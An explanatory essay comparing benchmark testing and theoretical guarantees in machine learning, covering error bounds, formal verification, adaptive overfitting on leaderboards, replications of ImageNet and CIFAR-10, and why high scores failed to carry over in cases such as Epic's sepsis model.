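# Benchmark-Driven Machine Learning and Theoretical Guarantees: What Each Can Show and What Each Costs

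## Testing a model and proving something about it

Machine learning builds computer programs from examples. Engineers give an algorithm many cases with the right answers attached, and the algorithm adjusts the program until its answers mostly match them. Much of today's image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation works this way. Because nobody wrote the program's rules, nobody can check it by reading them, so anyone who wants to rely on it needs other evidence. Most researchers test the program on cases that were not among the examples and count the mistakes. Fewer try to prove mathematical statements about the mistakes a program can make.

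### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a carmaker wants software that labels each photograph from a car's front camera "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The software is a *model*, a function that turns an input (the image) into an output (one of the two labels). Most image models are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. To set the parameters, engineers gather *training data*, photographs that people have already labelled, and run an algorithm that gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce a *loss function*, which measures the model's errors on the training data. The U.S. National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that training rarely brings the loss to zero. Even a loss of zero would not guarantee that the model labels new images correctly.

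Those later images are the ones the carmaker cares about, so the engineers keep some labelled photographs out of training to form the *test set*. If the test set holds 10,000 photographs and the detector labels 9,700 of them correctly, the detector's *measured error rate* is 300 out of 10,000, or 3%.

To get from those 10,000 photographs to the ones the camera will take next year, statisticians use the idea of a *distribution*: a description of which cases turn up and how often. Front-camera images from Phoenix in daylight follow one distribution, and images from Oslo in January follow another. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, defines the *true error rate* of a model c on a distribution D as the probability that c errs on an example from D:

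true error rate = Pr[c(x) ≠ y], for (x, y) drawn from D

Here x is an image and y is its correct label. Nobody can observe this number without having the whole distribution, which nobody has, so the measured rate serves as an estimate of it.

### What stands behind the 97%

As a plain count, "97% of 10,000 images" requires only the images and an answer key, but the key itself can contain errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation images of ImageNet, the best-known photo collection for testing image recognition. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong and found that a third of the images contained objects from more than one category. On the new labels, accuracy rose by as much as 1.2% for conventionally trained models and by 5–6% for language models that accept images, though the new scoring is more lenient because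 it counts any one of several valid labels as correct. A yes-or-no question about pedestrians should be easier to label than ImageNet's thousand categories. Still, an engineer who reports a 3% error rate is assuming that far fewer than 3% of the labels are wrong.

Labeling also takes most of the effort. Running an existing network on 10,000 images is easy, but Volkov and colleagues had to train seven annotators and repeatedly rewrite the labeling guidelines as new borderline cases turned up, such as whether a face in a mirror counts as a face.

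The 97% score is a sound forecast of the detector's accuracy in use only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images in use, each is drawn independently, and the engineers settle on the detector without knowledge of the test images. Even then, the forecast is about an average. If 1,000 of the 10,000 photographs show night scenes and all 300 mistakes fall among them, the detector is wrong on 30% of night images and never wrong by day, but its score is still 97%. The score also counts a missed pedestrian the same as a false alarm. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who sat on the Academies' committee, as saying that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average-case accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems worry about the worst case, above all where the system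 might hit a person.

The forecast allows for about three mistakes in every hundred images, so one missed pedestrian does not refute it. But 600 mistakes on a fresh, fair sample of 10,000 images from the same distribution would decisively refute it. The forecast would also lose its support if someone found test photographs in the training data, or enough errors in the test labels.

### A claim about every input in a set

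Small changes to an image can flip a model's answer. The National Academies reproduce a photograph of a school bus to which researchers added a faint pattern. The altered picture looks the same to people, but AlexNet, an influential image network from 2012, labelled it an ostrich. *Robustness* is a model's ability to stay accurate under a known range of such disturbances, and it can support a much stronger kind of claim than an average can.

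One claim to check about a pedestrian detector is that it outputs "pedestrian" for a given test photograph of a pedestrian and for every image that differs from it by at most two brightness levels in any pixel. There are too many such images to test individually. Even for a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, where each pixel has five permitted values, there are 5 to the power 10,000 images, a number with almost 7,000 digits. A proof can cover them all together. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes techniques that compute a guaranteed range for a network's output over a whole set of inputs. If the lowest possible score for "pedestrian" is above the highest possible score for "no pedestrian", the detector outputs "pedestrian" for every image in the set.

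Proofs of this sort belong to *formal verification*, a branch of computer science that engineers routinely use in designing integrated circuits. According to *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), it requires a mathematical model of the system, a model of its environment, and a *specification*, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The verifier then determines whether the system meets the specification. If it doesn't, the verifier typically provides a counterexample, a concrete run in which the system violates the specification.

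For a pedestrian detector, the specification is the hard part. The carmaker wants it to answer "pedestrian" whenever there is one, but nobody can write that down as mathematics. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying vision systems with simulators, starts from the fact that there is no exact description of what a pedestrian looks like, let alone one that allows for weather, light and camera angle. Breaking the concept into parts does not help much. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries a condition based on legs, torso, arms and head, but finds each of those just as hard to define. According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is in practice its set of training examples.

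Researchers therefore prove the properties they can state, but these are narrow. The brightness property covers only a tiny region around one reference image, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes local robustness specifications in general the same way. The property also requires only that the detector's answer stay the same. If the detector wrongly answered "no pedestrian" on the original photograph, a proof would show only that it is wrong throughout the region. Seshia and colleagues suggest writing the specification for the whole car instead of the detector, for instance "keep a minimum distance from any object while moving". That is easy to state, but the proof then needs a model of the car's surroundings, and they say that for rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables such a model should contain.

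Verification also requires computation and expertise. It gets harder as networks grow, and the National Academies still list better scaling as an open research problem.

One counterexample refutes a claim about every input in a set. If someone finds an image inside the certified region that changes the detector's answer, the proof or the software behind it contains an error, or the detector in the car differs from the one the verifier analysed. An accident involving an image outside the region does not refute the proof, which covers only images inside it.

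### A claim about every distribution

Other proofs range over distributions instead of inputs. These give an *error bound*, an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with a stated probability. Langford derives one from nothing more than a test score. Let m be the number of test images, k the number of mistakes, and δ the risk of being wrong that the engineers are willing to accept. For every distribution and every model, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set,

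true error rate ≤ k/m + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

For the detector, k/m is 0.03 and m is 10,000. With δ at 0.05, the square root is about 0.012, so the true error rate is at most 4.2% with 95% confidence. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which also describes repeated coin tosses, lowers the limit to about 3.3%. The 95% describes the procedure. If a thousand teams each drew their own test set and calculated the limit, on average at most about fifty would get a limit below the true error rate.

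This guarantee takes almost no extra work once the test is done, and it needs no definition of a pedestrian beyond the labels. It covers only the average error rate, so the mistakes could still cluster at night. Langford says the only assumption nobody can verify is that the examples come independently from the distribution, and the guarantee depends on it. Ten thousand frames from a few hours of video would violate that assumption, since each frame looks much like the one before, and so would moving the car from Phoenix to Oslo. A true error rate above the limit would not by itself refute the theorem, which allows for that with probability δ. The National Academies say that statistical guarantees on a model's loss exist but "make assumptions that are violated in practice".

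### Experiments that test an explanation

Langford's bound is a theorem about a test, so the difference between benchmark work and theoretical guarantees is not simply one between experiment and mathematics. Some experiments test an explanation rather than seek a score or a guarantee, and critics of the field's methods have asked for more of them.

*EfficientNet* (Tan and Le, 2019) reports both a benchmark score and a test of an explanation. The largest of its image networks matched the accuracy of the best earlier network on ImageNet with 8.4 times fewer parameters. Tan and Le credit better architecture, scaling and training settings together, so the score alone cannot show how much each contributed. To isolate the scaling, they took one small network with 77.3% accuracy and enlarged it in four ways, each requiring roughly the same amount of computation. Adding layers raised accuracy to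 79.0%, widening the layers to 78.9%, and using higher-resolution images to 79.1%. Increasing all three in proportion raised it to 81.1%. Their explanation that balance among the three matters would have failed if the balanced version had scored no better than the others. On ResNet-50, an older network, the balanced version led by only 0.7 points, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the starting network.

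Much of the effort in such work goes into ruling out other explanations. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) compares 40 image classifiers on composite pictures. It drops any classifier whose number of correct answers differs by more than 8 between 800 original images and 800 check images, to avoid mistaking a side effect of the image editing for an effect of the background.

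### 97.0% and one in a billion

According to the summary of the National Academies' report, the best computer-vision algorithm classifies 97.0% of ImageNet correctly, which is an error rate of 3%. The summary also gives a common baseline for safety-critical systems with an algorithmic component, an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Taken at face value, the two error rates differ by a factor of 30 million.

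The 97.0% is the higher of two accuracy figures that Tan and Le report. It is *top-5* accuracy, which, as *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) explains, counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the model's five most confident answers. The same network's *top-1* accuracy, which counts only its most confident answer, is 84.3%. Top-1 accuracy is the relevant measure for a car because the car has to act on a single answer, and because any detector with only two possible labels would score 100% on top-5 accuracy.

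This was not the best result on record. Tan and Le left combinations of several networks out of their comparison, and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a top-5 error of 2.25% for the winner of the 2017 ImageNet competition, two years before their result. Single-answer accuracy has also risen since Tan and Le's result, and the most accurate of the 40 classifiers in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* reaches 88.9%.

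None of these corrections closes the gap, since error rates of 3% and 11.1% are both more than seven orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁹. A bigger problem is that the summary gives no unit for the 10⁻⁹, and the report's first chapter, which refers to an international standard for safety-related software, mentions only "failure rates". A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so one failure in a billion images is a very different requirement from one in a billion hours. The comparison also sets a component against a whole system, and a car can still avoid a pedestrian its camera misses if its radar detects them. The comparison illustrates the scale of the gap but is not a sound basis for calculation.

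The pedestrian detector's 10,000 test images cannot confirm an error rate of 10⁻⁹, because a detector ten thousand times worse would usually make no mistakes on them. The National Academies conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap, and they want engineers to build systems that stay safe when the learned component fails, using extra sensors, fault detection, or a component that can report when it is unsure. Frueh also quotes George Pappas, who chaired the committee, on how differently the two professions work: safety engineers restrict the conditions in which a system may operate until it performs well enough, while machine-learning researchers try to build one model that works everywhere.

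## How benchmark competition works, and what a test score guarantees

The carmaker tested one model, its pedestrian detector, on its own photographs. Researchers more often compare many teams' models on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls competition over benchmark scores the main way machine learning advances.

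### The competition loop

An organiser picks a task, such as naming the object in a photograph, and collects examples with the right answers. The organiser gives competitors most of the examples as training data, which they may use however they like. The rest form the test set, and the organiser withholds their answers. Competitors submit their models' answers for the test examples, a program checks these against the withheld answers, and a public ranking, the *leaderboard*, shows each team's best score. When one team takes the lead, the others copy what helped, add something of their own and submit again.

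This loop took hold in speech recognition. In the mid-1980s many agencies and companies hesitated to fund artificial intelligence because its results had often fallen short of what was promised. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *Datasets*, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the U.S. defence research agency DARPA, overcame this reluctance by enlisting the National Institute of Standards and Technology to build shared speech datasets and grading his programme by how well systems did on them. The TIMIT dataset came out of this programme in December 1988, on a CD-ROM. It has separate training and test parts and holds about five hours of speech from 630 people, who each read ten sentences. Barocas and colleagues quote Kenneth Church, a speech and language researcher, as saying that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.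 Citing the linguist Mark Liberman, Barocas and colleagues call this arrangement the *common task method*.

Other fields adopted the practice. In 1987 a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began sharing datasets online so researchers could compare results on the same tasks. In the late 1990s Yann LeCun kept an informal leaderboard on his website for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions of its subscribers' film ratings, and received 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. The yearly ImageNet competition ran from 2010 to 2017. Research benchmarks often use public test data, though. In most ImageNet papers, researchers report scores they computed themselves on images whose labels are public.

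### Why it speeds up research

Barocas and colleagues describe a division of labour between organisers and competitors. The organiser frames the problem, gathers the data and checks the labels, which for ImageNet took about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries. Competitors are given all of this and don't need to know the subject. Entrants to the Netflix competition could do well without understanding films or viewers, since the data was a large table of ratings with most entries missing. They didn't need a journal's approval either, because a good score was enough evidence.

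Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, emphasises how few rules there are, summing up the method as splitting the data, allowing anything on the training part and ranking models on the test part. Donoho (2024), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, stresses that when data, code and a public challenge are all open, anyone can rerun the leading method and start improving it. The pressure to compete is strong because a new algorithm gets accepted largely by beating the best previous score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) uses Hardt's name for this, the "iron rule" of machine learning.

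A leaderboard can also draw attention to a method that received little when it was published. Researchers proposed matrix factorisation for film recommendation as early as 1998. It fills in missing ratings by finding a few hidden traits of films and viewers. The Netflix leaderboard made clear that it beat the usual approach of looking for similar viewers or films. A win does not show why a method won, however. Barocas and colleagues say that a record score probably has some scientific insight behind it, but that finding the insight can take further work.

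Hardt admits that none of this explains why the scores deserve trust. He calls the success of benchmarks "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson", because researchers broke the statistical rules for test sets from the start.

### The margin of error around a score

Those rules begin with a single model. Its measured error rate on n test cases is an average of n zeros and ones, with a one for each mistake. If the cases are independent draws that played no part in choosing the model, each entry's chance of being a one is the true error rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average can stray:

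Pr[ |measured error rate − true error rate| > ε ] ≤ 2 · exp(−2ε²n)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side equal to δ = 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 test cases, ln(40) is about 3.69 and ε is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.0136. This is a margin of about 1.4 percentage points in either direction, slightly more than the 1.2 points from Langford's formula, which gives only an upper limit on the error rate. Halving the margin requires four times as many test cases.

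Now suppose 1,000 teams each submit one model before anyone sees a score. The winner's score will probably flatter it, because luck helps decide who wins. If all 1,000 models had a true accuracy of 97% and made their mistakes independently, the top score would typically be about 97.5%. To allow for this, add up the chances of a misleading score. If each model has at most a certain probability of straying by more than ε, the probability that at least one of k models does so is at most k times as large. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the result:

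Pr[ at least one of k scores is off by more than ε ] ≤ 2k · exp(−2ε²n)

The margin becomes √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n), which is about 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 10,000 test cases. It applies to all 1,000 scores at once, including the winner's. Because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm, testing a million models would raise it to 3.0 points.

### When scores guide the next submission

The calculation works only if the models are fixed before any scores come out, but leaderboards are meant to let people react to scores. When earlier results on a test set guide later choices, scores on that test set can become inflated, which is called *adaptive overfitting*.

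Using earlier test scores to build new submissions can severely inflate the final score. Suppose a task has two possible labels and 10,000 test images, and an entrant submits 1,000 lists of random guesses without looking at any images. Each list scores about 50%, and luck puts roughly half of them above 50%, by 0.4 points on average. The entrant keeps the lists that scored above 50% and takes their majority answer for each image. Each kept list matches the test labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages, so the final list scores about 57%. On new images, the method would still be right half the time. The seven-point error is about three times the 2.3-point margin for models fixed in advance.

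With 4,000 lists, the margin for fixed models rises only to 2.4 points, but the coin-tosser's gain doubles to about 14. Mania, Miller and colleagues state in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that, in general, with k submissions and n test examples, the error for fixed models grows like √(log k / n), while a simple adaptive strategy can push it to the order of √(k / n).

The bound holds again if k counts every model that an entrant might have submitted after any possible series of scores. A score on 10,000 cases can take 10,001 values, so by the 1,000th submission there are up to 10,001⁹⁹⁹ possible series. Using that number for k gives a margin of about 68 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

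### Releasing less information

Too many histories are possible because each exact score reveals information about the hidden labels. Two proposals from 2015 reduce this information.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, place an algorithm called Thresholdout between the researcher and the test set, or *holdout*. The researcher submits a model, and the algorithm compares its average score on the training data with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, the researcher gets the holdout average with random noise added. The amount of noise is based on *differential privacy*, a technique for protecting personal data. It limits how much any single example can influence the output, so the researcher cannot fit a model to individual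 test examples.

Dwork and colleagues prove that, for independent test cases, this keeps the answers accurate for a number of questions that grows exponentially with the size of the holdout. But the guarantee lasts only while the number of models that fail the check stays within a limit, which grows at most with the square of the holdout's size. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) points out that users don't need to understand differential privacy, since they query the holdout much as they would an ordinary one.

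Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and made for leaderboards. The organiser sets a step size, say one percentage point. If a new submission beats the best error rate so far by more than one point, the leaderboard shows its score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it shows the old best score again. If the record is an error rate of 3%, the leaderboard shows 3% for a submission at 2.6% and 2% for one at 1.8%. The coin-tosser learns almost nothing, because hardly any list of random answers beats the record by a full step.

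The proof again works by counting histories. The recorded error rate starts at 100% or less and falls by at least one percentage point each time it changes, so it can change only about a hundred times, however many submissions arrive. A history is then a short list of when the record changed and to what. Far fewer histories are possible, so Hoeffding's inequality can cover them all, with an error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The Ladder is designed to guarantee only the best score so far, not every submission's score, because under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can accurately score many more than n² adaptively chosen models on n test cases.

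The guarantee is still loose at realistic sizes. With 10,000 test cases, 1,000 submissions, 95% confidence and the best choice of step, Blum and Hardt's theorem puts the leading score within about 16 points of the truth. That is far better than 68 points, but competitors often differ by less than one. The Ladder did better in experiments than the theorem guarantees. Under a deliberate attack, its scores became only slightly biased, while the ordinary leaderboard used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, quickly lost accuracy. On real submissions from one Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly, though Blum and Hardt note that little overfitting had occurred there.

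### Rebuilding two famous test sets

By 2019 researchers had been reusing the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for about a decade. CIFAR-10 consists of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Hardt's essay cites a count of more than 15,000 papers that report results on it. If reuse does serious damage, the damage should show up on these two benchmarks.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures. They took new CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and new ImageNet images from Flickr photos uploaded in a similar period to the originals. For ImageNet, they hired online workers and gave them the original instructions. Two of the researchers labelled the CIFAR-10 images, as students had done for the original. They then tested models published over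 a decade on 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images and 10,000 new ImageNet images.

Every model did worse. The drop was 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where it cancelled about five years of progress. The order of the models barely changed:

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
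| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance cannot explain drops this large, since the 95% margin on the new test sets is only about one point. That leaves adaptive overfitting or a difference between the old and new images. Recht and colleagues separated the two by comparing many models. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the old test images, so if overfitting were the cause, their gains over earlier models should be smaller on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images.

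Recht and colleagues also tested how much the choice of images affects accuracy. They recorded what share of the workers had accepted each ImageNet photograph as an example of its class, and built three test sets from the same pool. Average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original score on the photographs with the highest acceptance, 3.2 points below it on photographs with at least 70% acceptance, and 11.8 points below it on photographs chosen to match the acceptance rates of the original images. They had checked all the labels by hand, so the 14-point range came only from how obvious the pictures were.

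They could not work out what made the new pictures harder, or rule out a milder kind of overfitting that lowers every model's score by about the same number of points. They said that testing for such overfitting would probably take a second test set, drawn at random from the same pool as the first and kept hidden.

### The record on Kaggle

Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the competition, and a private part, used to determine the winner at the end. Competitors get no feedback from the private part until the competition is over, so a public score well above the private one suggests adaptive overfitting.

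Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. In most of these, the average gap was within two points and was as likely to favour the private score as the public one. The five with larger gaps all had very small test sets or a split that was not really random. One test set had about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but from only seven people.

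In a speech-recognition competition, the top tenth of submissions scored slightly higher on the private part of the test set than on the public part, even though the conditions for overfitting were nearly ideal. Teams made 24,263 submissions against 3,171 public test examples.

Roelofs and colleagues found that many competitions had more large gaps than a random split would produce, especially among the top submissions. But with hundreds of thousands of test cases, even a tiny gap is statistically detectable, and in the competitions they examined most closely, the gaps among top submissions were about one point at most. They suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set. Kaggle limits how often teams can resubmit and, to some extent, how precise the displayed scores are, so these competitions do not show what would happen with unlimited access.

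### Why the worst case has stayed away

Unlike the coin-tosser, most researchers are trying to build a better model, not exploit the test set. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers also follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. They publish and copy only clear improvements on the record score, so most scores never influence anyone's next model.

Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that competing models resemble one another. Both models in a pair were right or both were wrong on the same image 85% of the time, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. A thousand similar models are therefore far less likely than a thousand unrelated ones to include one that scores well by luck. With ImageNet's 50,000 images, an exact calculation allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, before the 95% margin exceeds one percentage point. Taking similarity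 into account makes that number about four times larger. These figures don't cover models chosen in response to scores, for which the mathematical benefit of similarity depends on stronger assumptions about how similar the models are.

All of these explanations rely on how people have behaved, and behaviour can change when a high score is worth more money. None of them gives a carmaker Hoeffding's margin, which still requires a fresh and well-guarded test set.

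### Rankings hold up better than scores

Hardt concludes in his essay, from results like Recht's, that model rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks and that accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. He notes that popular models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet.

His group tested the idea with a dataset called ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size and number of classes but is otherwise as different as they could make it. The group chose the images from a web crawl by their caption text, and nobody checked them by hand. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, popular network designs trained from scratch on ImageNot ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same amount.

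Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order stays the same. In its most basic form, each classifier has a skill s, each test set has an average difficulty d, and

accuracy = Φ(s − d)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. Raising d by 0.45 takes a classifier from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a weaker one from 85.6% to 73.0%. The measured CIFAR-10 results for classifiers with those old scores were 95.5% and 73.1%. Slightly harder pictures are thus enough to produce the whole pattern, including the smaller drops for better models, and no special robustness in the newer ones is needed. Recht and colleagues caution that this is an illustration and not an established explanation.

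Rankings have misled researchers before, however. In the 1990s support vector machines, a simpler kind of classifier, did about as well as neural networks on handwritten digits. On LeCun's 1999 leaderboard, the best of them had 0.8% error and the best neural network 0.7%, a difference of ten digits out of 10,000. Barocas and colleagues say that this parity was one reason interest in neural networks dwindled, and that researchers were late to recognise that neural networks were clearly better on newer benchmarks such as ImageNet. They also note that researchers rarely run the statistical tests needed to show that one model beats another. In the table above, NASNet was fourth on the old test, only 0.4 points behind the leader, and first on the new one.

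A ranking is also the wrong kind of evidence for some decisions. The carmaker can use it to choose which network to train, but not to estimate how many pedestrians the trained network will miss.

### Language models and leaderboards with many scores

In the ImageNet experiments, every model was trained on the same data. Large language models are trained on huge collections of web text, and outsiders usually don't know what a given model's training data contains. Hardt's essay compares this to an exam for which some students prepared far more than others. A worse model can score higher because its training data resembled the test. (Some models' training data may even have included the test questions, which is a separate problem.) His remedy is to train every model further on the same task-specific data before testing it, so that the test compares models after equal preparation. That comparison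 is useful to a developer who plans to adapt a model to a task, but not to a customer who will use the model as sold.

A second change is that language models do many tasks, so benchmarks combine many scores into one ranking. Hardt compares this to an election with tasks as the voters, and voting theory shows that every way of combining votes has defects. On popular multi-task benchmarks, adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones. He concludes that these leaderboards lack the stable rankings of the ImageNet years.

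Some organisers respond by asking people to find cases that the current best model gets wrong, then adding those cases to the data. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) analysed this scheme mathematically in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. If model builders can always reduce the error rate on the current data to ε, three rounds can reduce the error on the real task to the order of ε², so an ε of 5% would lead to an error of roughly 0.25%. Further rounds may not help, because models can lose what they learned from earlier data. The scheme works less well when some labels are wrong, because the search for model failures increasingly turns up labelling mistakes.

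Leaderboards with many scores also weaken the Ladder's protection. Every new record releases information about the test set, so the protection relies on records being rare. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that they stop being rare when users can weight the tasks as they please. Suppose model A has an error rate of 10% in mathematics and 90% in coding, model B has 40% in both, and model C has 90% in mathematics and 10% in coding. With equal weights, only B improves on A. But C is the best model for users who care only about coding, so it sets a record too.

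Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed number of tasks, the test set needed in the worst case grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When the number of tasks is large compared with that logarithm, the test set must grow with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from a thousand to a million submissions would then require about 32 times as many test cases, while a single-score leaderboard would need about twice as many.

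They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. The attack, which resembles the coin-tosser's, submits thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two language models, then combines the rules by majority vote. One version of the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. The other showed the task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on all tasks. On average across the four benchmarks, the attacker finished first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 49% of trials when the leaderboard showed overall scores, and in 95% when it showed task scores. The results varied widely by benchmark, and on HELM Lite the two figures were under 1% and 99%.

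These were deliberate attacks, with up to 32,768 submissions each. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary model development runs into the problem. The reassuring evidence from Kaggle and ImageNet comes almost entirely from leaderboards with one score.

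## Why high scores fail to carry over to use

Hoeffding's margin of error applies to new cases of the same kind as the test cases. Someone who buys or deploys a system usually also needs to know, for example, whether it will work in a particular hospital or on next year's software. A high score can fail to show this for at least six reasons. Several of them often occur together, as they do in a widely used program that warns hospital staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

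### Distribution shift

A model learns which features went with which answers in its training data. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases developers used to train and test a model and the cases it handles in use. If the new cases have different features, or the same features now go with different answers, the model makes more mistakes. A test set taken from the old data cannot reveal these additional mistakes.

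About one in three patients who die in American hospitals have sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large seller of medical-records software, released a model that regularly gives each patient a sepsis risk score, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

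The usual measure for such a model is the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 for the same model across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

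The model raised an alert in 6,971 of those stays (18%), yet it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67%). Only about one alert in eight was correct. A warning would help most when doctors have not treated a patient with sepsis with antibiotics in time. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the model identified 183 such patients.

Some of the fall from about 0.8 to 0.63 comes from differences in how sepsis was defined and timed, rather than from distribution shift. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted every case billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one public health authorities use, and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh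 said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other hospitals' tests of the same model have produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one definition of sepsis at four American health systems, and the original model's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. This is better evidence of shift because, with the definition fixed, the range must come mostly from differences among the hospitals and their patients.

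The same study tested version 2, which Epic released in 2022. Each of the four health systems had tuned it on its own past patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when it develops during a stay. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. To catch 60% of cases, Emory had to set its alert threshold at a score of 37 out of 100 and Michigan at 14. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more of its sepsis cases.

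### Shortcut learning

Some cues correlate with the right answer in the data but have little to do with the task. A model tends to learn such a *shortcut* because it reduces errors on the training data, and the shortcut also raises the test score because the test set came from the same source. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink will be missing when a model is used to help doctors make that judgement.

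Epic's original sepsis model may have had a similar weakness. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports on an analysis of 77,000 hospitalised adults. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time when the analysis used predictions from the whole stay. That figure fell to 62% with only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs of the doctors' own suspicion. A blood-culture order is a good sign of sepsis, but a doctor who has ordered one already suspects sepsis and doesn't need the warning.

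One way to look for shortcuts is to remove the information a task is supposed to require. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only language model on 100,000 practice questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. The model has about 3 billion parameters and was released roughly nine months before the benchmark, so its earlier training data is unlikely to have included the questions. On held-out questions, still without images, it outscored every leading image-reading model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

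The result shows how much can be inferred from the benchmark's wording. A question about where a fluid build-up lies implies that there is one. The result does not show that the larger models ignored the X-rays, and part of the small model's lead probably came from training on questions of the same style. Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images.

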